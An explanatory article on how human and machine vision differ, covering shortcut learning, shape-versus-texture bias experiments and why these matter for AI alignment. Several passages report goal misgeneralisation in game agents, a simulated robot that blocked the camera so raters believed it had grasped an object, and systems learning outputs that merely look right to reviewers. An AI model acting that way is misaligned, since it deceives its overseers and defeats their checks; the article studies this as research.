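# Differences between human and machine vision as an alignment problem

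## Why differences between human and machine vision can be an alignment problem

Machine vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Its most studied task is image classification, which means choosing the right name for a photograph from a fixed list, such as cow, guitar or school bus. Computer models have matched people on some of these tests since about 2015, but they often rely on different cues. A person recognises a cow mostly by its outline, while a model may depend on the pattern of the hide or the grass around the animal.

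Differences between human and machine vision matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. People often convey their intentions by labelling or judging pictures, and they often check a system's work by looking at it. If the person and the system rely on different parts of a picture, the system can learn the wrong thing from the labels or judgments, and the person can miss its mistakes.

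### How a model learns to name a picture

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which turns the grid into a score for each possible label. The parameters start out random, so the answers do too. Developers then train the network on photographs that people have labelled. A formula called the loss function measures how far the answers are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to bring the next answers slightly closer. After many rounds, the developers test the network on labelled photographs that they left out of training. Because the loss function only compares answers with labels, the network can learn to use any property of the photographs that brings the two closer.

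For much of the field's recent history those photographs came from ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts that its creators presented it in 2009 with over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, when the usual collections held tens of thousands of images. In most papers "ImageNet" means a smaller set taken from it for a competition, with 1,000 categories, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the steps in making the competition data: choosing the categories, collecting candidate pictures through several search engines, and annotating them. The choice of categories was peculiar, with 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Training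 a model to tell that many breeds apart plausibly encourages it to pay close attention to fur.

Three families of model come up throughout the research. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let each patch take in information from all the others at every layer, so even early layers can relate distant parts of the image. Vision–language models are trained on images and text together. CLIP, an influential early example, learned to match images with captions and can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. Many later models attach an image encoder, often a vision transformer, to a large language model that answers questions about the image. The encoder is usually small compared with the language model,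 and *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) gives this imbalance as one explanation for answers that follow patterns in text instead of the image.

### Two rules, one test score

A cue is a property of an image, such as outline, texture, colour or background, that can help to decide what the image shows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate how cues can mislead with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. Each rule correctly classifies every training image and every new image made in the same way. The network learned to go by position, so it did no better than guessing when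 the stars and moons were moved to other places.

Position in this example is a spurious cue, one that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A rule that relies on position is a shortcut, which works on test images similar to the training images but fails when the correlation no longer holds. A change between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given is called a distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues give the same explanation for failures on real photographs, where a model that seems to recognise cows may fail on a cow standing on a beach. They also point out that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning the shortcut with the stars. The rule a network learns depends on its architecture, loss and optimisation as well as on the data.

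If two rules give the same answer on every training image, they have the same loss, and further training on those images cannot favour the intended rule by its answers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in the 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that there are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and so 2^(2^65536) ways of sorting them into two classes. Labelling a million images still leaves 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) rules that fit the labels. Most of these are gibberish that no network would learn, so the count by itself proves little about real models, but it does show that something other than the labels must determine which rule a network learns.

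In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All scored about 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images, against about 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same categories. Some of that rise is expected, since the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and models that are mostly wrong can be wrong in many different ways. The pixelated images are better evidence, because the ordinary test score did little to predict which copies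 would do well on them.

Equal accuracy does not show that two copies of one network follow the same rule, so it can hardly show that a network and a person do. Geirhos and colleagues call the belief that equal accuracy implies a shared strategy the "same strategy assumption". They compare it with a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls but were smelling the paint. Direct comparisons support the suspicion that networks and people follow different rules. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), one person's mistake on a distorted image predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's.

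### The argument in steps

An early form of the alignment argument concerned smiles. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that photographs of smiling people fit more than one category. One of them takes in tiny molecular smiley faces, and a superintelligence with that category might make those in vast numbers. The present-day argument needs no superintelligence:

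1. People tell AI systems what to do partly through labels, demonstrations and ratings, and they base these on what they see.
2. Many rules fit any finite set of such labels, including rules that use cues people ignore.
3. Training can therefore produce a system that follows one of those other rules while its test scores look fine.
4. Where the cues separate, the system's actions follow the cue it learned and depart from what people meant.
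5. A person who checks the system looks at the scene in the human way, and so may miss the departure or even reward it.
6. So a system can act against its users' intentions although nobody gave it a wrong label, and human oversight may not correct it.

The claims about labels and training are well supported. How much harm a mistake causes depends on what the system does. Misfiling a holiday photograph is a nuisance, but an agent that clicks, drives or grasps will act on the same mistake. Research on classifiers gives the least support to the claim about oversight, because anyone who can see the cow can see that the label is wrong. Supporting that claim requires cases where people can judge only by appearances, such as the simulated robot that put its hand between the camera and an object and so appeared to its human raters to have grasped it.

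*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. Young children, for example, believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. A child and an adult who both want equal shares may therefore disagree about whether the shares are equal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) formalises this idea for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the method neglects the concepts behind the behaviour, it can draw systematically wrong conclusions about the goals. Not every difference is a fault, however. Geirhos and colleagues note that a medical system may be worth having because it improves on human performance.

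### Not seeing, using another cue, pursuing another goal

A model that fails to recognize a cow on a beach may be unable to extract the animal's shape, or it may extract the shape but give more weight to the sand. An agent may also fail because it competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. These failures can produce the same wrong output, but they need different remedies.

Incapacity is the easiest of these to test for. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran what amounts to this test on composite pictures of land birds and water birds. They trained a network on pictures in which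 the background always matched the type of bird. On test pictures that broke this pattern, its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of images where it did worst) was 38.4%. With the same birds on plain grey, it was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. So the network could recognise the birds, but the background had been overriding them. Across several such tests, retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and label were uncorrelated, matched or beat the best existing remedies.

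The bird network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have already taught it about birds, but the researchers found similar results on other data without pretraining. However, when an easy cue (a handwritten digit) was always reliable in training and the intended cue (a photograph of a car or truck below the digit) was much harder, they could no longer recover the intended cue well from inside the network, so networks do sometimes fail to learn the intended cue.

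Recent work on vision–language models mostly finds that the models encode the visual evidence but don't use it in their answers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a blue banana. How strongly a model encoded the image barely predicted whether its answer would follow the image (the score was 0.528, where 0.5 is chance). *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found that the image encoders of six models registered alterations that did not change the models' answers. This is limited evidence of unused information, because an encoder can register that a picture has changed without encoding the fact a question asks for. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) tries to address this limitation by bounding the share of errors for which the model had encoded sufficient evidence, and it also finds that the main bottleneck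 is using that evidence.

The clearest cases of a system pursuing a goal other than the intended one are agents in games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Shah and colleagues show both incapacity and pursuit of the wrong goal in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when its view was turned upside down, but when paired with a guide that took the wrong order, it followed the guide efficiently and accumulated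 penalties.

These categories overlap in the maze. The agent that goes to the yellow gem prefers colour over shape as a cue, and it also pursues a different target. When an agent identifies its target by a cue, using a different cue can mean pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that capability and goal are hard to separate at all for classifiers. "Goal" in this work describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require an inner desire or even an internal representation of the goal.

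### The objection that this is ordinary unreliability

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still deny that they concern alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator likes them is still aligned, and knowing more would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. By that definition, a robot that relies on the wrong visual cue has a vision problem, which better vision would fix. Hibbard similarly replied to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a tiny smiley face. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the evidence for misgeneralised goals weak at the time, and noted that people are unlikely to deploy a system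 whose wrong goal also makes it incompetent.

The objection seems right for a classifier that only outputs labels, since it makes little sense to ask what such a program is trying to do. For agents, the dispute is partly about how to define "alignment", and Christiano allows that a broader definition would be defensible. The rest of the dispute is about remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which normally improve generalisation may be useless or harmful when a system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The two readings therefore lead to different predictions about whether such measures will help.

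If the problem is ordinary unreliability, it should fade as models improve, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models and concluded that scaling alone does not mitigate bias. On *VMMU* (2025), a test made up of Vietnamese questions with images, Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest error rate, 12.08%. But in 47.16% of its errors, the highest share of any model tested, it gave the same answer as it did without the image. These errors occurred on under 6% of all questions, however.

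The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias² (the consistent part) and variance (the scatter). The share due to variance runs from 0, for a model that always errs the same way, to 1. They studied language models and found more scatter the longer the models reasoned, but the same measurement could be made on an agent that looks at a scene. Scatter would favour the sceptic. Consistency alone would not refute the sceptic, since a cracked lens also produces consistent errors, so one also has to check whether the agent is doing something else well. Robotics researchers have begun to measure this. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a "shortcut rate", the share of trials under a distribution shift in which a robot attempts the task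 that went with the visual cue instead of the one in its instructions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), one robot policy never succeeded at the instructed task after the shift but scored 0.65 on a similar measure, which means that it was often doing a different task.

The most important evidence would be how well human reviewers catch errors caused by differences between human and machine vision. If they catch these errors as readily as any others, more testing on unusual images should fix most of the problem, and calling it an alignment problem adds little. If they miss these errors more often, and training on their approval makes the errors more common, then the system is learning to produce outputs that look right to reviewers rather than outputs that do what people need. Improving the machine's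 vision would not fix that by itself.

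## Experiments that set shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct label doesn't reveal which of them a network used. A cue-conflict image separates the two by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. An observer's choice between "cat" and "elephant" shows whether the answer was based on shape or texture.

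Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) designed the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to decide between two accounts of how convolutional networks recognize objects. The usual account is that a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects. The other is that it relies mostly on patches of surface pattern. The researchers first tried simpler tests, in which networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But networks do badly on any unfamiliar kind of image, and line drawings are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, so unfamiliarity is less of a concern.

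### How the test works

Each image combines two photographs, such as a cat on a white background and a close-up of elephant skin. The researchers made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The technique passes both photographs through a network that can already recognise objects. It records which visual features the network detects in the cat photograph and where they are. It records only which features tend to occur together in the skin photograph, whatever their position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both records.

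Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car and knife, with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture photographs show many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images, 1,200 of which take their shape and texture from different categories.

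Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. They had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. The researchers translated the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

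The score is called shape bias. If n_s is the number of images for which an observer names the shape, and n_t the number for which the observer names the texture, then:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. Someone who answers "cat" (the shape) 60 times, "elephant" (the texture) 20 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 60/80, or 75%.

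People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%, followed by indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

The contrast held in some variations of the experiment. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar texture bias, and people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. However, the networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers created the conflicting images by filling silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, an early sign that the result depends on how the images are made.

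### Retraining on painted photographs

The bias could come from the networks' design or from the photographs they learned from. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur keeps its shape, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. They used a different style transfer method from the one that produced the test images, so a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to the method used in training.

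They checked that the paint had removed texture as a usable cue by training networks that can only process small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the painted ones. The 70% figure means that a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without relating one part of an object to another.

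A ResNet-50 trained on the painted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to favor either shape or texture, and the training images account for much of the difference.

A network trained on both painted and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned (trained a little further) on ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%). It was also better at locating objects when built into a detection system.

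Whether shape bias makes networks robust, as the paper's title suggests, is less clear. In one set of tests, the network trained only on painted photographs did better than the standard network on most of the noise and contrast distortions. But it did slightly worse on ImageNet-C, which covers 15 corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7 for the standard network. Training on both painted and ordinary photographs lowered the error score to 69.3. This suggests that the variety of the training images matters at least as much as a preference for shape.

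### Where the bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of texture bias in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for a network to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

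Random cropping is a more likely cause of the texture bias. Networks usually train on random crops of each photograph, which can be as small as 8% of its area. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% when trained on random crops and 28.4% when trained on center crops.

Data augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random, had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues added colour distortion, blur and noise, kept at least 64% of each photograph, applied the alterations more often and trained for longer. Together these raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%. The network classified 38.3% of images by shape, up from 11.7%, and 23.3% by texture, down from 48.4%. It also recognised more hand-drawn sketches (30.5% against 22.4%) but fewer ordinary photographs (71.1% against 76.6%). Texture is a useful cue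 on ImageNet, so a network that relies less on it can lose accuracy.

The many dog breeds in ImageNet seem to explain networks' reliance on texture only partly, if at all. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that need no labels, then added a final classifier trained on the usual labels. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 32.3% when trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. Another label-free task gave only 14.4%. A third, called SimCLR, gave 37.0%, but a network trained with labels and the same image alterations reached 40.4%.

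Architecture affected shape bias less than augmentation did. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode their shape. The researchers froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal activity. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, these classifiers identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to identify in the layers that turn this activity into a label. Similarly, the bird network of Kirichenko and colleagues relied on backgrounds for its labels even though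 it had encoded the birds.

### How CLIP's preference changes

Models trained on captions have a weaker texture bias, which develops during training. *Evolution of CLIP representations* tracks CLIP models of several sizes through training. All of them rely strongly on texture at first and then shift towards shape, though they remain more texture-biased than people. Their agreement with people about which parts of an image stand out, and about simpler perceptual judgments, peaks early and then declines, even as their shape bias becomes more like that of people.

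Further training can reverse the shift towards shape. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP moved back towards texture after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and more so with high-resolution images. CLIP kept its shape bias when fine-tuning used its original method of matching images with text. This suggests that language is part of the cause. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a shift towards shape after adding language to the training of image encoders.

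Size is a poor predictor of shape bias among CLIP models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measured a shape bias of 54% for one model and 63% for a smaller one trained on the same data. Much larger models may be different, since *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) cites a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

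### Problems with the images and the score

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these numbers are unreliable, partly because of problems with the images. All 1,280 come from the same 160 shape photographs and 48 texture photographs, and style transfer gives no control over how much of each cue survives. In one image, elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. In others, outlines leak into the texture. Across many networks, accuracy at naming the shapes in cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local shape better than global shape.

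The textures are also hard for people to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with each other more about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

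The right baseline for human shape bias on these images is not 50%, because people recognise the shapes more often than the textures. A person with no preference would name whichever cue was recognisable and choose at random when both were. With recognition rates of 78% for shape and 42% for texture, and assuming that the two are independent, that person would have a shape bias of about 71%. Geirhos and colleagues measured 95.9%, which is well above this, so people probably do prefer shape.

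The score has a flaw of its own, because it is a ratio. Suppose that two networks each classify 1,000 images. One names the shape 80 times and the texture 20 times, which is 8% and 2% of the images. The other names the shape 800 times and the texture 200 times, or 80% and 20%:

- 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8
- 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8

Two networks can both have a shape bias of 80% even if one of them recognises almost nothing. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures. This criticism does not apply to the augmented networks of Hermann and colleagues, which named the shape more than three times as often as before.

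Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to preselected classes. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, but the scoring allows only cat and dog, its answer counts as cat. They tested a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all labels allowed, the networks named the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%, on average. With restricted answers, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels allowed and 40% with restricted answers. But the people in the original experiment also had only 16 icons to choose from, so a fair comparison with them requires some restriction.

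### Testing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, whose 6,000 images each contain only one cue, so shape and texture never conflict. The shape images show white contours on a black background and come from ten categories that people recognise by their form, such as hourglasses. The texture images are made of rearranged patches from inside an object and come from ten categories with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

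A network ranks all the labels it knows, and its score depends on where the right one comes. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over N images is the network's sensitivity to that cue, where r_i is the rank of the right label for image i:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ (1/r_i)

Shape preference is then shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. The benchmark also reports the sensitivities separately, so it can distinguish the two networks in the example above.

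On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. This fits the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, who suppressed one cue at a time, that such networks do not rely strongly on texture. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny changes designed to mislead it, greatly raises shape bias on the cue-conflict test but does not increase the use of either cue on REFINED-BIAS. Among 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

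REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. It compares the outlines of hourglasses with the surfaces of strawberries, so a balanced score may partly reflect the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding less distinctive categories leads to mixed results. The shape images, which are white contours on black, are also unlike the photographs in ImageNet, a problem that cue-conflict images were meant to avoid. Convolutional networks got only 46% of the shape images right on average. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods designed to promote shape did raise shape preference, which assumes that those methods work as intended.

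### Adding shading and depth

Most conflict images convey shape mainly through an object's outline, but people also use shading. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) added shading in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* by using computer models of 100 objects in ten categories. They rendered each object from 12 angles with each of 100 textures, which made 120,000 combinations. They made a flat version of each combination, with only an outline filled with texture, and a version with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another.

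The experiment tested five networks, three of them ResNet-50s with different training. On the flat images, the networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27% of the time, an average shape bias of 56%. With shading, the average rose to 70%. Some of the texture bias in earlier experiments may therefore have come from images that left out much of the shape information.

The networks and the 125 people in the study did different tasks. The networks gave one answer to each image, and the researchers counted whether it matched the shape or the texture. The researchers told the people to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. On flat images, people named 87% of shapes and 56% of textures correctly. These figures measure what people can recognise, not which cue they would choose, so they don't provide a human shape bias to compare with the networks' 56%. Cutler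 and colleagues reply that the difference in tasks cannot explain why people were better than the networks at naming shapes. Even if every texture answer from the networks counted as a correct shape answer, their score would be only about 61%. This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't establish which cue people prefer.

People and networks also used the shading differently. When objects were seen from a typical angle, people were 95% correct with or without shading. From unusual angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading at typical angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks use it as one more surface pattern that resembles their training images.

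The researchers then retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, using shaded images with uninformative textures. The model's accuracy at naming the shape in shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%. The test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so this result overstates how well the model would do on new objects. Still, it is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks often encode shape without giving it much weight.

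### Vision–language models

Models that answer questions about pictures fall between the older networks and people in shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed such models the original cue-conflict images and asked which of 16 options best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% to 73.8%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations behind the current ones.

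The table gives some results from Gavrikov and colleagues. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all images for which the model named the shape.

| Model | Shape bias | Named shape or texture | Named shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 33% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 53% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 61% |
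| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 53% |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias, but InternVL-Chat named the shape more often. The ratio therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order as a measure of how well they recognise shapes. GPT-4V's score in the last column is low partly because it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

The language model affects whether a vision-language model relies on shape or texture. The full models' shape bias differed from that of their image encoders by −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. In three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely, the encoder passed on information about both cues, but the language model assigned nearly all its confidence to one answer. Rewording the question moved InternVL-Chat's shape bias between 49% and 72%, and shifting answers toward texture was usually easier than shifting them toward shape.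 Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to name the texture. Training on human feedback made almost no difference to shape bias in the two LLaVA models for which a comparison was possible.

Image generators do match people on this test. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024) used them to classify pictures by adding noise to each picture, having the generator reconstruct it once for each possible label, and choosing the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, while individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

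### From forced conflicts to ordinary photographs

Images in which shape and texture conflict can show that two observers follow different rules. People and ResNet-50 both recognise ordinary cats, but when a cat has elephant skin, people classify it as a cat and ResNet-50 classifies it as an elephant. The test also gives some indication of what will happen when shape and texture conflict outside the laboratory, as when someone covers a car in a printed pattern.

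Shape bias is much less informative about how far a network depends on texture in an ordinary photograph, where shape and texture agree. Suppose one network gives texture 55% of the weight in its decisions and another gives it 95%. Both will classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant every time, so both will have a shape bias of zero. Yet if the texture of an ordinary cat became hard to see, the first network would probably still recognise the cat and the second might not.

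A network's shape bias varies with the test used to measure it. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 22% on the style-transfer images, 56% on the flat images of Cutler and colleagues, 69% on their shaded ones and 51% on REFINED-BIAS. Training on painted photographs as well as ordinary ones raised the score on the flat images by only two points, to 58%, which is evidence against the idea that such training gives a network a general preference for shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that results varied strongly between object categories even within the original test.

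Shape bias is also a poor predictor of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues found that among versions of one architecture trained differently, those with more texture bias on the cue-conflict test were more accurate, but among different architectures trained in the same way, those with more shape bias were more accurate. A more direct way to measure a network's dependence on texture is to remove the texture from photographs, leave the other cues in place, and see how much accuracy falls.

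## Experiments that remove one cue at a time

A cue-suppression experiment damages one cue in ordinary photographs, for example by removing the colour from a picture of a cat or smoothing its fur. Unlike in a cue-conflict image, none of the cues suggests a wrong answer. The score is the share of accuracy that remains:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered images / accuracy on the original images

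Someone who recognises 90% of the originals and 45% of the altered images has a relative accuracy of 50%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used this design to challenge the cue-conflict test. They argue that a conflict between two cues may only reveal which is more conspicuous. They also have three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues carried out the test:

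- The "texture" in the images includes colour and pieces of shape. A boat in the style of a chair contains recognisable bits of chair.
- Style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture has an advantage over the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes. This may have encouraged them to go by shape.

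The original paper gives some support to the objection about backgrounds, since the networks' texture bias was weaker when texture filled only a silhouette.

### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They made four altered versions of each photograph. To disrupt global shape, meaning the overall outline and arrangement of parts, they cut the photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape as well, meaning short contours and small parts, they used a six-by-six grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photograph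 to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, with the same brief exposure as in the cue-conflict experiment. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, which replaced the icons, or clicked a "not clear" button. The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the network's top answer regardless of probability produced nearly the same pattern.

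The table shows relative accuracy for people and some of the 12 networks.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
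| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, and nearly three quarters when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. This fits the results of further tests that suppressed two cues at once, in which the networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

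Training made a large difference. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the one trained with the modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, kept 62% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle, compared with 28% for the other. CLIP came closest to people overall.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

The manipulations differ in strength, so comparing the columns of the table is risky. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained in 800 photographs, using almost the same filter setting as in the experiment. The filter left texture at 52% of its original level and shape at 80%. The finer shuffle left shape at 18% and texture at 100%. So the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half of the texture was gone, and nearly three quarters when more than four fifths of the shape was gone. Removing more of the texture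 might have lowered its accuracy much further.

The shuffling result is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the texture hypothesis. Each piece of a shuffled photograph keeps its fur or feathers, so a network that needed only those should have performed well. But part of the drop in performance may come from the shuffling itself, which creates a grid of artificial edges that were absent from the network's training images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that some modern training recipes already damage images in similar ways, such as by blanking out squares, which could inflate those networks' scores on this test.

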